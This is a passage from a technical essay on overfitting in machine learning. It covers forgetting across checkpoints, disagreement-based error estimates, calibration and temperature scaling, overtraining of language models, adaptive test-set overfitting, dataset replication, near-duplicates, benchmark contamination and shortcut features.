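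If the final network has lost something useful, its earlier versions should be able to supply it. Stern and colleagues saved checkpoints, which are copies of the network from different epochs, and looked for the one that was right most often where the final network was wrong. They combined the two networks' class probabilities in a weighted average, then looked for another checkpoint to correct the remaining mistakes, and so on. Half of the test images served to choose the checkpoints and weights, and the other half to measure accuracy. On ImageNet, they compared this method with two simpler ones that average the same number of checkpoints:

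| Network | Final network | Checkpoints chosen by forgetting | Evenly spaced checkpoints | Last checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.74% | 76.52% | 75.72% | 76.42% |
| ConvNeXt large | 82.92% | 83.96% | 83.86% | 83.02% |
| ViT base | 79.16% | 80.34% | 79.11% | 79.53% |
| MaxViT tiny | 82.51% | 83.81% | 83.78% | 82.93% |

The gains from their method are between 0.78 and 1.29 points by their count. (Running many checkpoints on every input is slow, but they later trained a single network to imitate the average.)

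### Overfitting or fluctuation

A forget fraction above zero is not enough to show overfitting. Jordan's networks, trained with different seeds, provide a baseline. When two fully trained CIFAR-10 networks are equally accurate, exactly one of them is right on about 4.2% of test images, so the first is right and the second wrong on about 2.1%. That 2.1% doesn't reflect forgetting, because the networks were trained separately. If a single network's predictions on difficult images fluctuate similarly from epoch to epoch, it will classify some images correctly at epoch e and incorrectly at the end of training by chance.

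Stern and colleagues reply that many of the images that the final network got wrong had been classified correctly for much of training. This rules out a brief lucky moment, but not the possibility that the network gets an image right 60% of the time, like one of Jordan's, and happens to get it wrong at the end. Long runs of wrong answers late in training would be better evidence, but they too can arise by chance. In the clean CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet runs, the step size shrank towards zero, so predictions probably settled, and an image that was wrong at that point would have stayed wrong.

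The gains from checkpoints don't settle the question either, because averaging also cancels random fluctuations. For three of the four ImageNet networks, one of the two simpler averages comes within about 0.1 points of the method that looks for forgotten images. That method has a clear advantage only for the ViT, where it beats the better of the simpler averages by 0.8 points.

Comparing checkpoints from one run with separately trained networks can help show whether forgetting is random or systematic. If it is mostly random, averaging independent networks should work at least as well as averaging checkpoints, because their fluctuations are less alike. If the last epochs do systematic damage, every independent network will have it, and only earlier checkpoints can undo it. In *Forget Me Not* (Stern, Corn and Weinshall, 2025), a single network reached 78.9% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100, averaged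 checkpoints 79.4%, and averaged independent networks 82.1%. The order of the two averages reversed when 40% of the training labels were wrong and each class's wrong labels always named the same other class. A single network then reached 50.0%, independent networks 55.2%, and checkpoints 63.4%.

The second result looks like real overfitting. The wrong labels form a consistent pattern, so networks that fit them tend to make the same mistakes. Averaging can't cancel those mistakes, but earlier checkpoints had fitted fewer of the wrong labels. With 20% of labels wrong in this way, checkpoints led independent networks by only 0.7 points. When wrong labels were spread randomly across all TinyImageNet classes, independent networks were about two points better, as expected if their errors partly cancelled.

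On clean data, much of the forgetting could be fluctuation, but the larger forget fractions of bigger networks and the ViT result suggest that some of it isn't. Stern and colleagues suggest a mechanism based on networks whose layers are all linear. Such networks learn the directions in which the data vary most before the others. An image that the main directions classify correctly can be misclassified once the network has learned the others. Early in training, about a sixth of the CIFAR-100 images that a deep network would later forget were also forgotten by the linear model, so this mechanism is at best a partial explanation.

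A more direct test would train many networks with different seeds and record, for each test image, the share of networks that get it right at epoch e and at the end of training. Local overfitting would make this share clearly drop for some images as training went on, whereas fluctuation alone would not.

### Estimating test error from disagreement

The rate at which two trained models disagree on test inputs sometimes almost equals their test error. Nakkiran and Bansal reported this in 2020 for pairs of models, including neural networks and decision trees, trained to zero training error on separate datasets. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) found that it also held approximately for ResNet-18s trained on the same CIFAR-10 images with different seeds. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), a thesis that includes this work, reported the same result on CIFAR-100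 and the house-number dataset SVHN, and for other convolutional networks. This is surprising because measuring disagreement takes no labels, so someone with two trained networks and enough unlabelled images could apparently estimate the test error.

The explanation is *calibration*, which here means that the share of networks voting for a class matches how often that class is right. Among the images that 30% of retrained networks call a cat, for example, 30% should really be cats. Take a two-class problem and all the inputs for which a share q of networks votes for the first class:

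- Two networks disagree if one votes for each class, which has probability 2q(1 − q).
- By calibration, the true label is the first class with probability q. A network is wrong if its vote and the label differ, which also has probability 2q(1 − q).

Averaged over all inputs, disagreement equals test error. A similar argument works for any number of classes.

Jordan's experiments provide a separate check. With two classes, calibration implies that the variance of test error between seeds is about the test error divided by 2n, where n is the number of test images. Jordan tested this on 511 two-class tasks, each made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in a different way. The formula predicted the standard deviation of test error across these tasks with an R² of 0.996.

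In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) accept the mathematics but doubt that it is useful. They found that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when someone would want a warning about test error. Checking calibration on a new dataset also requires labels, which could be used to measure test error directly.

The equality between disagreement and test error also fails for benign interpolators. When labels are noisy, a nearly optimal classifier gives the same answer after almost every retraining, but the labels still differ from that answer at the Bayes error rate. On Nikolaou's artificial task, which has a Bayes error of 15%, two random forests trained on different samples disagreed on 1.4% of inputs, while their test error was 15.4%. The forests were far from calibrated, since nearly all of them agreed on answers that were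 right only about 85% of the time. For the nearest-neighbour rule, whose predictions behave like fresh noisy labels, disagreement was 30% and test error was 27%, and the two become equal as the amount of data grows.

Like expressed information, disagreement between models trained on different samples is therefore closer to a measure of excess error than of test error. Nikolaou proves that with two classes, if the most frequent prediction is the best one at every input, excess error is never larger than disagreement. The original experiments can't easily show which of the two errors disagreement tracks, because most labels in their image datasets are unambiguous, which makes the Bayes error small and excess error nearly the same as test error.

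In the chemistry study, churn was between 52% and 77% of test error on all nine benchmarks. On the BBBP benchmark, churn was 8.5% and test error was 16.2%. The examples shared between bootstrap samples may explain part of the difference, but anyone who used churn to estimate test error would have greatly underestimated it.

Changing only the seed can be even more misleading. In Miller and Blume's simulation, logistic regression gave identical predictions every time it trained on the same data, so its disagreement was zero, but it was wrong about 26% of the time. The nearest-neighbour rule has no random seed, but its predictions depend heavily on which noisy labels are in the sample.

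Disagreement may be better for ranking models than for estimating their error. Nikolaou trained overparameterised candidates on two separate halves of a noisy dataset and chose the one whose predictions changed least between halves. Over 15 real datasets, the extra error from not choosing the best candidate was 60% lower than when using a held-out set with noisy labels to choose. The method can fail when a candidate is too simple to fit the real pattern, because it may give the same wrong answers whichever half it is trained on. It can also fail when the label noise favours particular wrong classes.

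## Test loss that rises while accuracy improves

Test error counts wrong answers regardless of the network's confidence. Training usually minimises *cross-entropy loss*, which on a single example is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. This loss depends on confidence, so test loss can rise while test error falls.

The network computes a score for each class, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities proportional to e^score. With two classes, cross-entropy is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the correct class's score minus the other class's. As with linear classifiers, the training loss keeps falling as the scores grow, even after the network fits every training label. Doubling all the scores changes no predicted class, but it reduces the loss on a training example with m = 5 from 0.007 to 0.00005. On a test example that the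 network gets wrong by the same margin, it increases the loss from about 5 to about 10.

Suppose a two-class network gets 95 of 100 test cases right and is 99% confident in every prediction. Each right answer has a loss of 0.01 and each wrong one a loss of 4.6, so the mean loss is about 0.24. After more training, it gets 96 right and is 99.99% confident in every prediction. The right answers add almost nothing to the loss, but the four wrong ones have a loss of 9.2 each, so the mean rises to about 0.37. Someone watching only the loss would conclude that the network had begun to overfit, even though its accuracy had improved.

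### Calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues gave the first clear account of this in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and cut the learning rate at epoch 250, which immediately lowered both test error and test loss. The loss then rose for the rest of training, while test error fell from 29% to 27%. They concluded that large networks do overfit, but that this harms their predicted probabilities rather than their classifications.

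Calibration applies to a single network's confidence as well as to the votes of many retrained networks. Of all the predictions that a calibrated network makes with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. To measure departures from this, researchers sort test predictions into bins by confidence and compute the *expected calibration error* (ECE):

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

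The ECE is about 4 percentage points at both stages of the example, because confidences of 99% and 99.99% are almost equally far above the true accuracy. But cross-entropy penalises the 99.99% confidence much more heavily. ECE also ignores how well a network distinguishes the classes. With ten equally common classes, a network that gave every class a 10% probability for every image would have an ECE of zero. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) points out that estimates of ECE from bins are also biased.

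Guo and colleagues found that making networks deeper or wider tended to reduce test error but worsen calibration. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet trained without random layer-skipping had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for the much older and less accurate five-layer LeNet. Strengthening the penalty on large weights kept improving calibration well past the point where accuracy peaked. Guo and colleagues don't claim to have shown what causes the overconfidence, but fitting the training set is a likely reason. A network that fits every training label with near-total confidence is almost perfectly calibrated on its training data. If it is equally confident on test data, its ECE is close to its test error.

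Not all newer networks are poorly calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that both accuracy and calibration get worse when test data come from a different source than the training data. In some recent families of networks, however, calibration declined so slowly that the loss of accuracy probably mattered more in practice.

### Correcting the confidence with one number

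*Temperature scaling* divides all of a trained network's scores by one number, the temperature T. Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on held-out data. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, but the choice of T doesn't affect which class scores highest, so accuracy stays the same.

Using a single temperature reduced the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%, and that of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet from 5.48% to 1.86%. Guo and colleagues also tried a separate factor for each class, but the factors were nearly equal and helped no more than a single temperature. A more flexible correction, with about 10,000 parameters for CIFAR-100, overfitted the 5,000 held-out images and raised the ECE to 25.49%.

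Scaling the scores by a single number worked, which shows that most of the measured miscalibration came from their overall size. Training had made the network too confident almost everywhere, without damaging its choice of class. ECE is an average, so even when it is low after scaling, the network may be overconfident about some kinds of image and underconfident about others.

Temperature scaling also resolves the disagreement between loss and accuracy in the example:

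| | Accuracy | Confidence | Loss | Best temperature | Loss after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 95% | 99% | 0.24 | 1.6 | 0.20 |
| Later | 96% | 99.99% | 0.37 | 2.9 | 0.17 |

Berta and colleagues use this idea to split the loss into two parts. *Refinement error* is the loss that remains after the best possible correction of the probabilities, and *calibration error* is the part the correction removes. In the example, refinement error falls from 0.20 to 0.17, while calibration error rises from 0.04 to 0.20.

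When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the two parts of the loss reached their minimums at different epochs, and the epoch with the lowest total loss minimised neither part. They recommend choosing the epoch with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling. In repeated runs with two networks on three image datasets, this generally gave a lower final test loss than choosing by the unscaled loss and scaling afterwards. Results on small or easy tabular datasets were less clear.

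A theoretical study, *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022), supports a similar procedure. Choosing the strength of the weight penalty to minimise classification error and then applying temperature scaling gave the best test error and good calibration. Scaling also removed a peak in miscalibration near the interpolation threshold.

### Language models that write better with a worse loss

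A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, and its loss is the cross-entropy averaged over tokens. *Perplexity* is e raised to that average. Both depend on the probability the model assigns to one reference text, even though many other texts might be just as good.

In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) deliberately overfitted language models by training each one for 20 epochs on the same 2,000 short passages of fiction, until the training loss was near zero. The models then continued 300 passages from fiction, news and Wikipedia, always choosing the most probable next token. Human raters compared each continuation with the original text. For the longer continuations, the table gives the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the model's version or judged the two equally good.

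| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Preferred or equal, before | Preferred or equal, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion weights | 245 | 467 | 4.9% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | 34 | 545 | 17.1% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 36 | 389 | 25.6% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 29 | 255 | 34.4% | 52.4% |

The improvement was not due to copying. Fewer than 2% of the texts shared a run of more than ten tokens with the training passages, and blocking such copying barely changed the ratings. But the comparison overstates hyperfitting's advantage, because ordinary models tend to repeat themselves when they always choose the most probable token. When the original 8-billion-weight Llama chose its tokens partly at random, as is common in practice, it scored 38.5%, which cuts hyperfitting's advantage from 17 points to about 4.

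Hyperfitting also made the models much more confident, raising the average probability of Llama's top token from 48% to 74%. A lower temperature would also raise that probability, but without changing which token comes first. Hyperfitting must therefore have changed the ranking of tokens, which does not happen with the overconfidence that temperature scaling corrects. *Beyond Temperature* (2026) reproduced the effect and found that the quality of the generated text diverged from the usual likelihood measures.

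### Many passes over the same solutions

Validation loss can also mislead on tasks with right answers. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained language models on long worked solutions. Every run had 51,200 training steps, but some repeated a small set of examples while others went through a large set once. The table shows average accuracy on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions.

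| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Olmo3-7B's validation loss rose substantially with more epochs, yet its accuracy more than doubled before levelling off. Part of the gain came from learning to finish answers within the length limit, since unfinished answers count as wrong. Models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their answers, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs. The token that ends an answer is one among thousands, so the average loss hardly reflects whether a model has learned to produce it.

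The two Qwen models did eventually get worse, and the smaller one lost more than half of its peak accuracy. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest stopping when the model predicts nearly every training token correctly, which is about where the gains ended. (The runs with more epochs also had fewer different examples, so repetition may not be the only reason for the decline.)

Models trained from scratch also show a delay between rising loss and falling performance. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) studied models that generate text by gradually filling in missing tokens. When these models were trained on the same data enough times, their validation loss rose, but their performance on other tests typically didn't decline until much later.

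Validation loss is still useful for comparing similar runs. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned models on four business tasks and used another language model to grade the results. When they varied only the learning rate and batch size, runs with lower loss usually got higher grades, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88. When they varied the number of epochs, loss reached its minimum by about the second epoch and then rose, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks, while grades held steady or improved. They trained on answers already revised to pass the same grading, which may have favoured closely fitted models.

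### Reinforcement learning on one problem

In *reinforcement learning* on mathematics, a model writes its own answers and training makes the correct ones more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on a single problem. Its accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, matching the result from training on 1,209 problems.

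Accuracy on the training problem approached 100% within 100 steps, but test accuracy kept rising. Averaged over six mathematics tests, it rose 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 when the model trained on one problem, and 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 when it trained on a different one. By step 1,860, the model's answers to the first training problem mixed correct working with multilingual gibberish. Its answers to test problems were still readable, and the model got 74% of MATH500 right.

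Training on one problem is more varied than it seems, because the model wrote 1,024 new answers to it at every step. An extra loss term rewarded varied output, and without it the model improved little after step 150. However, much of the total gain did not depend on solving the problem, since training with that term alone, and no reward for correct answers, raised MATH500 accuracy to 63.4%. Wang and colleagues also attribute part of the improvement to better-formatted answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training can bring out existing abilities than that one problem can teach mathematics.

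With more training problems, the extra fitting can fail to improve validation accuracy. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), a larger Qwen model trained for 20 epochs on the MATH training set. After epoch 5, its success rate on training problems rose from 68.69% to 77.06%, but validation accuracy stayed near 72%. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) measures the benefit of further training directly, as the largest test gain after the training reward levels off, for training sets of 8 to 2,048 examples.

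### When the rising loss is a real harm

A rising test loss matters when people act on the probabilities. Suppose a hospital sends a case to a doctor whenever the network is less than 99.9% confident. In the two-class example, the earlier network would send every case, but the later one would send none, so no doctor would check its four mistakes. Temperature scaling would correct the stated confidence if new patients resemble those in the held-out data. If the loss still rises after temperature scaling, the network's probabilities have probably become less informative about the right answer, and changing the temperature will not fix that.

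Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that the task score doesn't cover. In one run by O'Neill and colleagues, the score on a separate instruction-following test fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. Validation loss on the task also measures this damage poorly. In another comparison, two eight-epoch runs with different learning-rate schedules had almost the same validation loss, 0.13 and 0.14, but scored 0.15 and 0.39 on the instruction test.

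The harm may appear only when someone trains the model again. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) gave two copies of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model the same amount of training on the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems. One copy was trained on 4,480 solutions once each, and the other on 579 solutions about eight times each. Both then solved about 95% of held-out problems. After one epoch of training on unrelated everyday instructions, the first copy still solved 94.8%, but the second only 86.0%. A third copy, trained on the same 579 problems just as often but with a new solution nearly every time, was unharmed.

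Before the instruction training, likelihood showed signs of the later damage, but accuracy did not. On solutions written by the original model, the copy trained on repeated solutions had a loss 0.111 higher per token than the original model, while the other two copies had barely changed. The damage was also easy to repair. After a harsher round of instruction training cut the second copy's accuracy to 59.3%, five training steps on new solutions restored almost all of the lost accuracy.

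Sheikh trained small additional matrices and left the original weights fixed, so full fine-tuning might behave differently. A higher loss of this kind also doesn't prove that a model is fragile. Another copy, trained without repetition on solutions that favoured the model's most probable choices, showed three-quarters of the increase in loss, yet the harsher training did not harm it.

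## When the test set hides overfitting

A rising test loss can make a network look worse than it is, but a good test score and a small train-test gap can also hide a failure. This can happen when people use the test examples to choose between models, when test examples also occur in the training data, or when the training and test sets share a flaw.

### Choosing models by their test scores

Suppose a team compares 200 networks that all have a population error of 10% and make unrelated mistakes. On 10,000 test images, chance alone gives their test errors a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, so the lowest test error will be about 9.2%, which is 0.8 points too low.

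The standard bound extends Hoeffding's inequality to k classifiers by allowing it to fail with probability δ/k for each one. If the team fixes all k classifiers before seeing any test results, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of them satisfies

population error ≤ test error + √((ln k + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

With n = 10,000 test examples and δ = 5%, the last term is 1.2 percentage points for one classifier, 2.0 for 200 and 2.9 for a million. Trying many models is therefore fairly safe, as long as earlier scores don't influence later models.

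In practice, people usually choose new classifiers after seeing how earlier ones scored on the test set. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls the resulting problem *adaptive overfitting*. In an extreme example, someone makes 1,000 lists of random answers to a two-class test with 10,000 examples and gets a score for each list. They flip every answer in the lists that score below 50%, then take a majority vote of all the lists. Each list is now right on about 50.4% of the test examples, and the vote is right on about 60%, but on new data the vote would still be right only half of the time. The bound for fixed classifiers would have allowed a gap of only 2.2 points between test accuracy and accuracy on new data. With k lists and n test examples, the gap in this attack grows roughly with √(k/n) instead of √(ln k/n).

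### New test sets for old benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had been tuning networks on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for about a decade. To find out whether this had inflated the scores, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. They took 2,000 images from Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR-10 came from, and 10,000 from the photo site Flickr for ImageNet. (For ImageNet, the original images were the validation set, which most researchers use as a test set.) Every network did worse on the new images:

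| Model | Benchmark | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet (best) | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 points |
| Random features | CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points |
| PNASNet (best) | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 points |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |

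The drops are too large to be chance, but the models' ranking hardly changed. If reuse of the test set had caused the drops, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, because researchers had tuned them for longer on the old ones. Each extra point of accuracy on the original test set came with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They acknowledged that their results didn't exclude a form of adaptive overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

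Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, allows a cleaner comparison. It splits each test set into a public part, on which entrants see their scores during the competition, and a private part that decides the winner. The split is normally random, so neither part should be systematically harder. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions, some with tens of thousands of entries. In all but five of the 34 that used accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was within 2 points, and the differences centred on zero. One of the five exceptions had a split that wasn't properly random. The other four had very little test data, including one whose 4,000 examples came from only seven people.

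Some adaptive overfitting probably did occur. Differences too large to be due to chance were more common than expected, especially among the top entries, although the effect was typically below 1 point. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples. Tuning can do more harm in other settings. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found overfitting to the validation data in about 40% of tuning runs.

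One likely reason the effect is small is that competing models make many of the same mistakes, as *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues. Only images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong can affect which scores higher, so if there are few of them, luck has less influence on which model is chosen.

### Why accuracy fell on the new images

Small details of how people select images can change accuracy a lot. For ImageNet, paid annotators picked the candidate photographs that showed a given class. The share of annotators who pick an image is its *selection frequency*. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same Flickr candidates. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set with an average selection frequency of 0.73, 3.2 points lower on the set at 0.85 and 2.1 points higher on the set at 0.93.

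The first of these sets, the one in the table, was supposed to match the original images' selection frequencies, which averaged 0.71, so it should have been about equally hard. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. Recht and colleagues had estimated each selection frequency from only about ten annotators. Many Flickr candidates were poor examples of their class, and some got into the new test set because they happened to get more votes than they would have from a larger group of annotators.

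When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new annotators, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the supposedly matched ones. Correcting for this difference reduced the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 3.6, give or take 1.5, while a simpler correction left 4.6 points. Test set reuse therefore probably accounts for at most a few points on ImageNet, and other differences between the two sets may explain those too.

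The correction also weakens the argument from the slope, because each extra point on the original images now comes with 1.01 ± 0.09 extra points on the new ones. There is still no sign that later models gained less on the new images, but they no longer clearly gained more.

The evidence conflicts on whether the new CIFAR-10 test images are similar to the originals. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), an earlier report on the new images, added half of them to the training set and tested on the other half. Accuracy rose only from 84.9% to 85.1% in one run and 85.4% in another, which the report presented as evidence that the two sets were similar. But the test was weak because it added only 1,010 images to 50,000. *AutoSciDACT* (2025) used a statistical test on the images' features and found a clear difference between the original and new test sets. *Deephys* (2023) links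 a drop of about 10 points on a second replication, CIFAR-10.2, to mislabelled and difficult images.

### Near-duplicates

When a test image closely resembles a training image, the network can classify it correctly by reproducing the label it memorised for the training image. This counts as success on new data, so test error falls below the error on images that don't resemble the training set, and the train-test gap shrinks.

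Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, used a network's features to find the most similar training image for every CIFAR test image, then checked the closest pairs by eye. They counted exact copies, different versions of the same photograph and very similar photographs as duplicates. Of the 10,000 test images in each dataset, 286 in CIFAR-10 and 891 in CIFAR-100 had a duplicate in the training set. A ResNet-110 misclassified none of the CIFAR-10 duplicates and 2.9% of the CIFAR-100 duplicates, compared with 5.3% and 26.1% of the full test sets.

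They then replaced the duplicates, including a few within the test sets, with new images from Tiny Images. Across six networks, error rose by an average of 0.41 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 points on CIFAR-100. The ranking of the networks changed only on CIFAR-10, where two swapped places. Duplicates therefore explain only a small part of the accuracy drop on the new CIFAR-10 test set, which was 8.3 points for Recht and colleagues' ResNet-110.

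The effect isn't always noticeable. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) describes networks trained on a huge collection of images and then adapted to smaller datasets. Removing near-duplicates from the test sets barely changed the networks' accuracy. That makes sense if near-duplicates are rare or the networks would have classified them correctly anyway.

### Leaked questions in language models

Language models train on so much web text that test questions easily end up in the training data, a problem called *contamination*. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this happens, including copies of the benchmark files, blog posts that discuss the solutions and deliberate inclusion to raise scores. Removing exact copies leaves paraphrases and translations in the data.

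One way to detect contamination is to test models on new questions of the same kind. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned 1,205 problems, called GSM1k, to match the GSM8K benchmark. People solved an average of 4.4 of the new problems in 15 minutes and 4.1 of the old ones, so the new problems were probably no harder. Some models still scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. The drop tended to be larger for models that gave a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K test set, which suggests that they had partly memorised it.

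The leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop in accuracy on the new problems. Contamination had inflated the score of Phi-2, a small model. Its accuracy fell by 6 points, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

Later studies changed existing questions instead of writing new ones. When *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) altered GSM8K questions, logical errors rose by 6 points for Gemma 2 2B and about 1 point for GPT-4o, but fell by 2 points for Llama 3.2 3B. *VeRA* (2026) added a control, since rewriting a problem can make it harder. Across 16 models, accuracy fell by an average of 14.2 points on new versions of problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but by only 1.0 point on a control set rewritten in the same way.

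Testing a model on altered questions can also miss part of the effect of contamination. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) used 2,048 invented programming tasks, each with four possible answers and no way to work out the right one. For each model and programming language, Singh trained one copy on the answers to half of the tasks and another on the answers to the rest. Models were right about 25% of the time on tasks whose answers they had not seen, as expected from guessing. Seeing the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. Almost all of this gain remained when the tasks were reworded, and 2.8 to 5.6 points remained when their structure was changed. A contaminated model may therefore do well on reworded questions too. The gain may be a different size on ordinary benchmarks, where a model can also find the answer by reasoning.

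The most direct evidence is a model that reproduces test questions it was not shown. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often continued with other questions from the same test set, word for word and with the reference answers, and in one case it reproduced a typo.

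When every recited question counted as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last of the four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. This adjustment shows how much of a score comes from recited questions, but not how much the leak raised it, because the model might have answered some of them correctly anyway. Dividing ERNIE's adjusted score by the share of questions it did not recite gives its accuracy on those questions:

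| Benchmark | Questions recited | Original score | Adjusted score | Accuracy on questions not recited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% |

On GSM8K, the model got about 92% of the recited questions right, only 6 percentage points more than the questions it did not recite. These figures don't show whether the model could solve most of these problems without having seen them, or had also seen the questions it did not recite.

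*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports signs of leaked tests in models that work as agents. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned rules that were not in its instructions and appeared to come from the hidden tests. Its predecessor did so on one task.

### Flaws that both sets share

Random splitting makes the test set resemble the training set, including its flaws. If a feature gives away the label in both sets, a classifier can use it as a shortcut and do equally well on both. Even an unlimited supply of test examples from the same source would not reveal the problem.

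The data for a 2014 Kaggle competition on detecting the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, contained such a feature. Competitors had to distinguish simulated particle collisions that produced a Higgs boson from background events. Each event had a weight, which physicists use to make the simulated events add up to the numbers expected in a real experiment. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) explains that the weight almost certainly reveals the label, because it depends on how the simulation generated the event. The organisers therefore left the weights out of the test data.

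If the simulation weights had been left in the data, a classifier that relied on them might have had 1% error on both the training and test sets. The train-test gap would be zero, and performance wouldn't drop on a private test set either. But real collisions don't come with simulation weights, so the classifier would be useless for finding Higgs bosons in them.

Systematic label errors have a similar effect. Suppose 3% of the animals in a dataset are coyotes, and the annotators labelled every coyote "dog". A network that learns this mistake and gets everything else right has zero training error and zero test error, but it is wrong about 3% of the animals. A network that identifies every animal correctly has a test error of 3%, so the worse network gets the better test score. Random label errors don't have this effect, because they contain no pattern that a network could learn from the training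 set and apply to the test set.

### Finding the cause

To detect adaptive overfitting, a team needs examples from the same source that have not influenced any decision. Setting these aside at the start is easiest, because collecting them later can change the distribution, as it did for ImageNet. *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends keeping several test sets and using the old one for validation after each round of testing.

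Researchers can check for overlap between the training and test data by searching for duplicates, including altered copies. When the training data are secret, as they are for many language models, outsiders can check whether the model recites test questions, or compare its scores on old and new questions. Recitation is strong evidence that the training data included test questions, but a model that doesn't recite them may still have trained on them.

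A flaw shared by the training and test sets is harder to find, because new data from the same source will probably have it too. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes two replications of CIFAR-10 that also drew on Tiny Images, and a third dataset, CINIC-10, that adds pictures from ImageNet. If networks relied on a quirk of Tiny Images, only CINIC-10 would be likely to expose it. A drop in accuracy on data from another source doesn't identify the flaw, since the new images may just be harder. Removing a suspected shortcut from the test inputs, or having experts independently relabel a sample, is a more specific check.

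## Which measure detects which failure

All the checks described so far need something besides the trained network and its training set, such as held-out labels, a second training run or new data. Researchers have long tried to predict the train-test gap without any of these, using quantities computed from the trained network:

- The *weight norm* is the overall size of the weights. A variant, the *spectral measure*, multiplies together the most that each layer can stretch its input.
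- The *path norm* multiplies the squared weights along every route from input to output, adds up the results and takes the square root.
- The *margin* is how far the score of the correct class exceeds the next highest score on the training examples.
- *Sharpness*, the opposite of flatness, is high if a small change to the weights can raise the training error a lot.
- *PAC-Bayes measures* combine weight size with flatness. A common one is √((‖w‖²/(4σ²) + ln(n/δ) + 10)/n), where ‖w‖ is the weight norm, n the number of training examples and σ the size of the random weight changes that the network tolerates before its training error rises noticeably.

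Anyone with 10,000 labelled test images can measure the train-test gap directly, so weight size and the flatness of minima are mainly of interest as explanations of why networks generalise. If small weights or flat minima are the reason, they should predict which networks generalise better.

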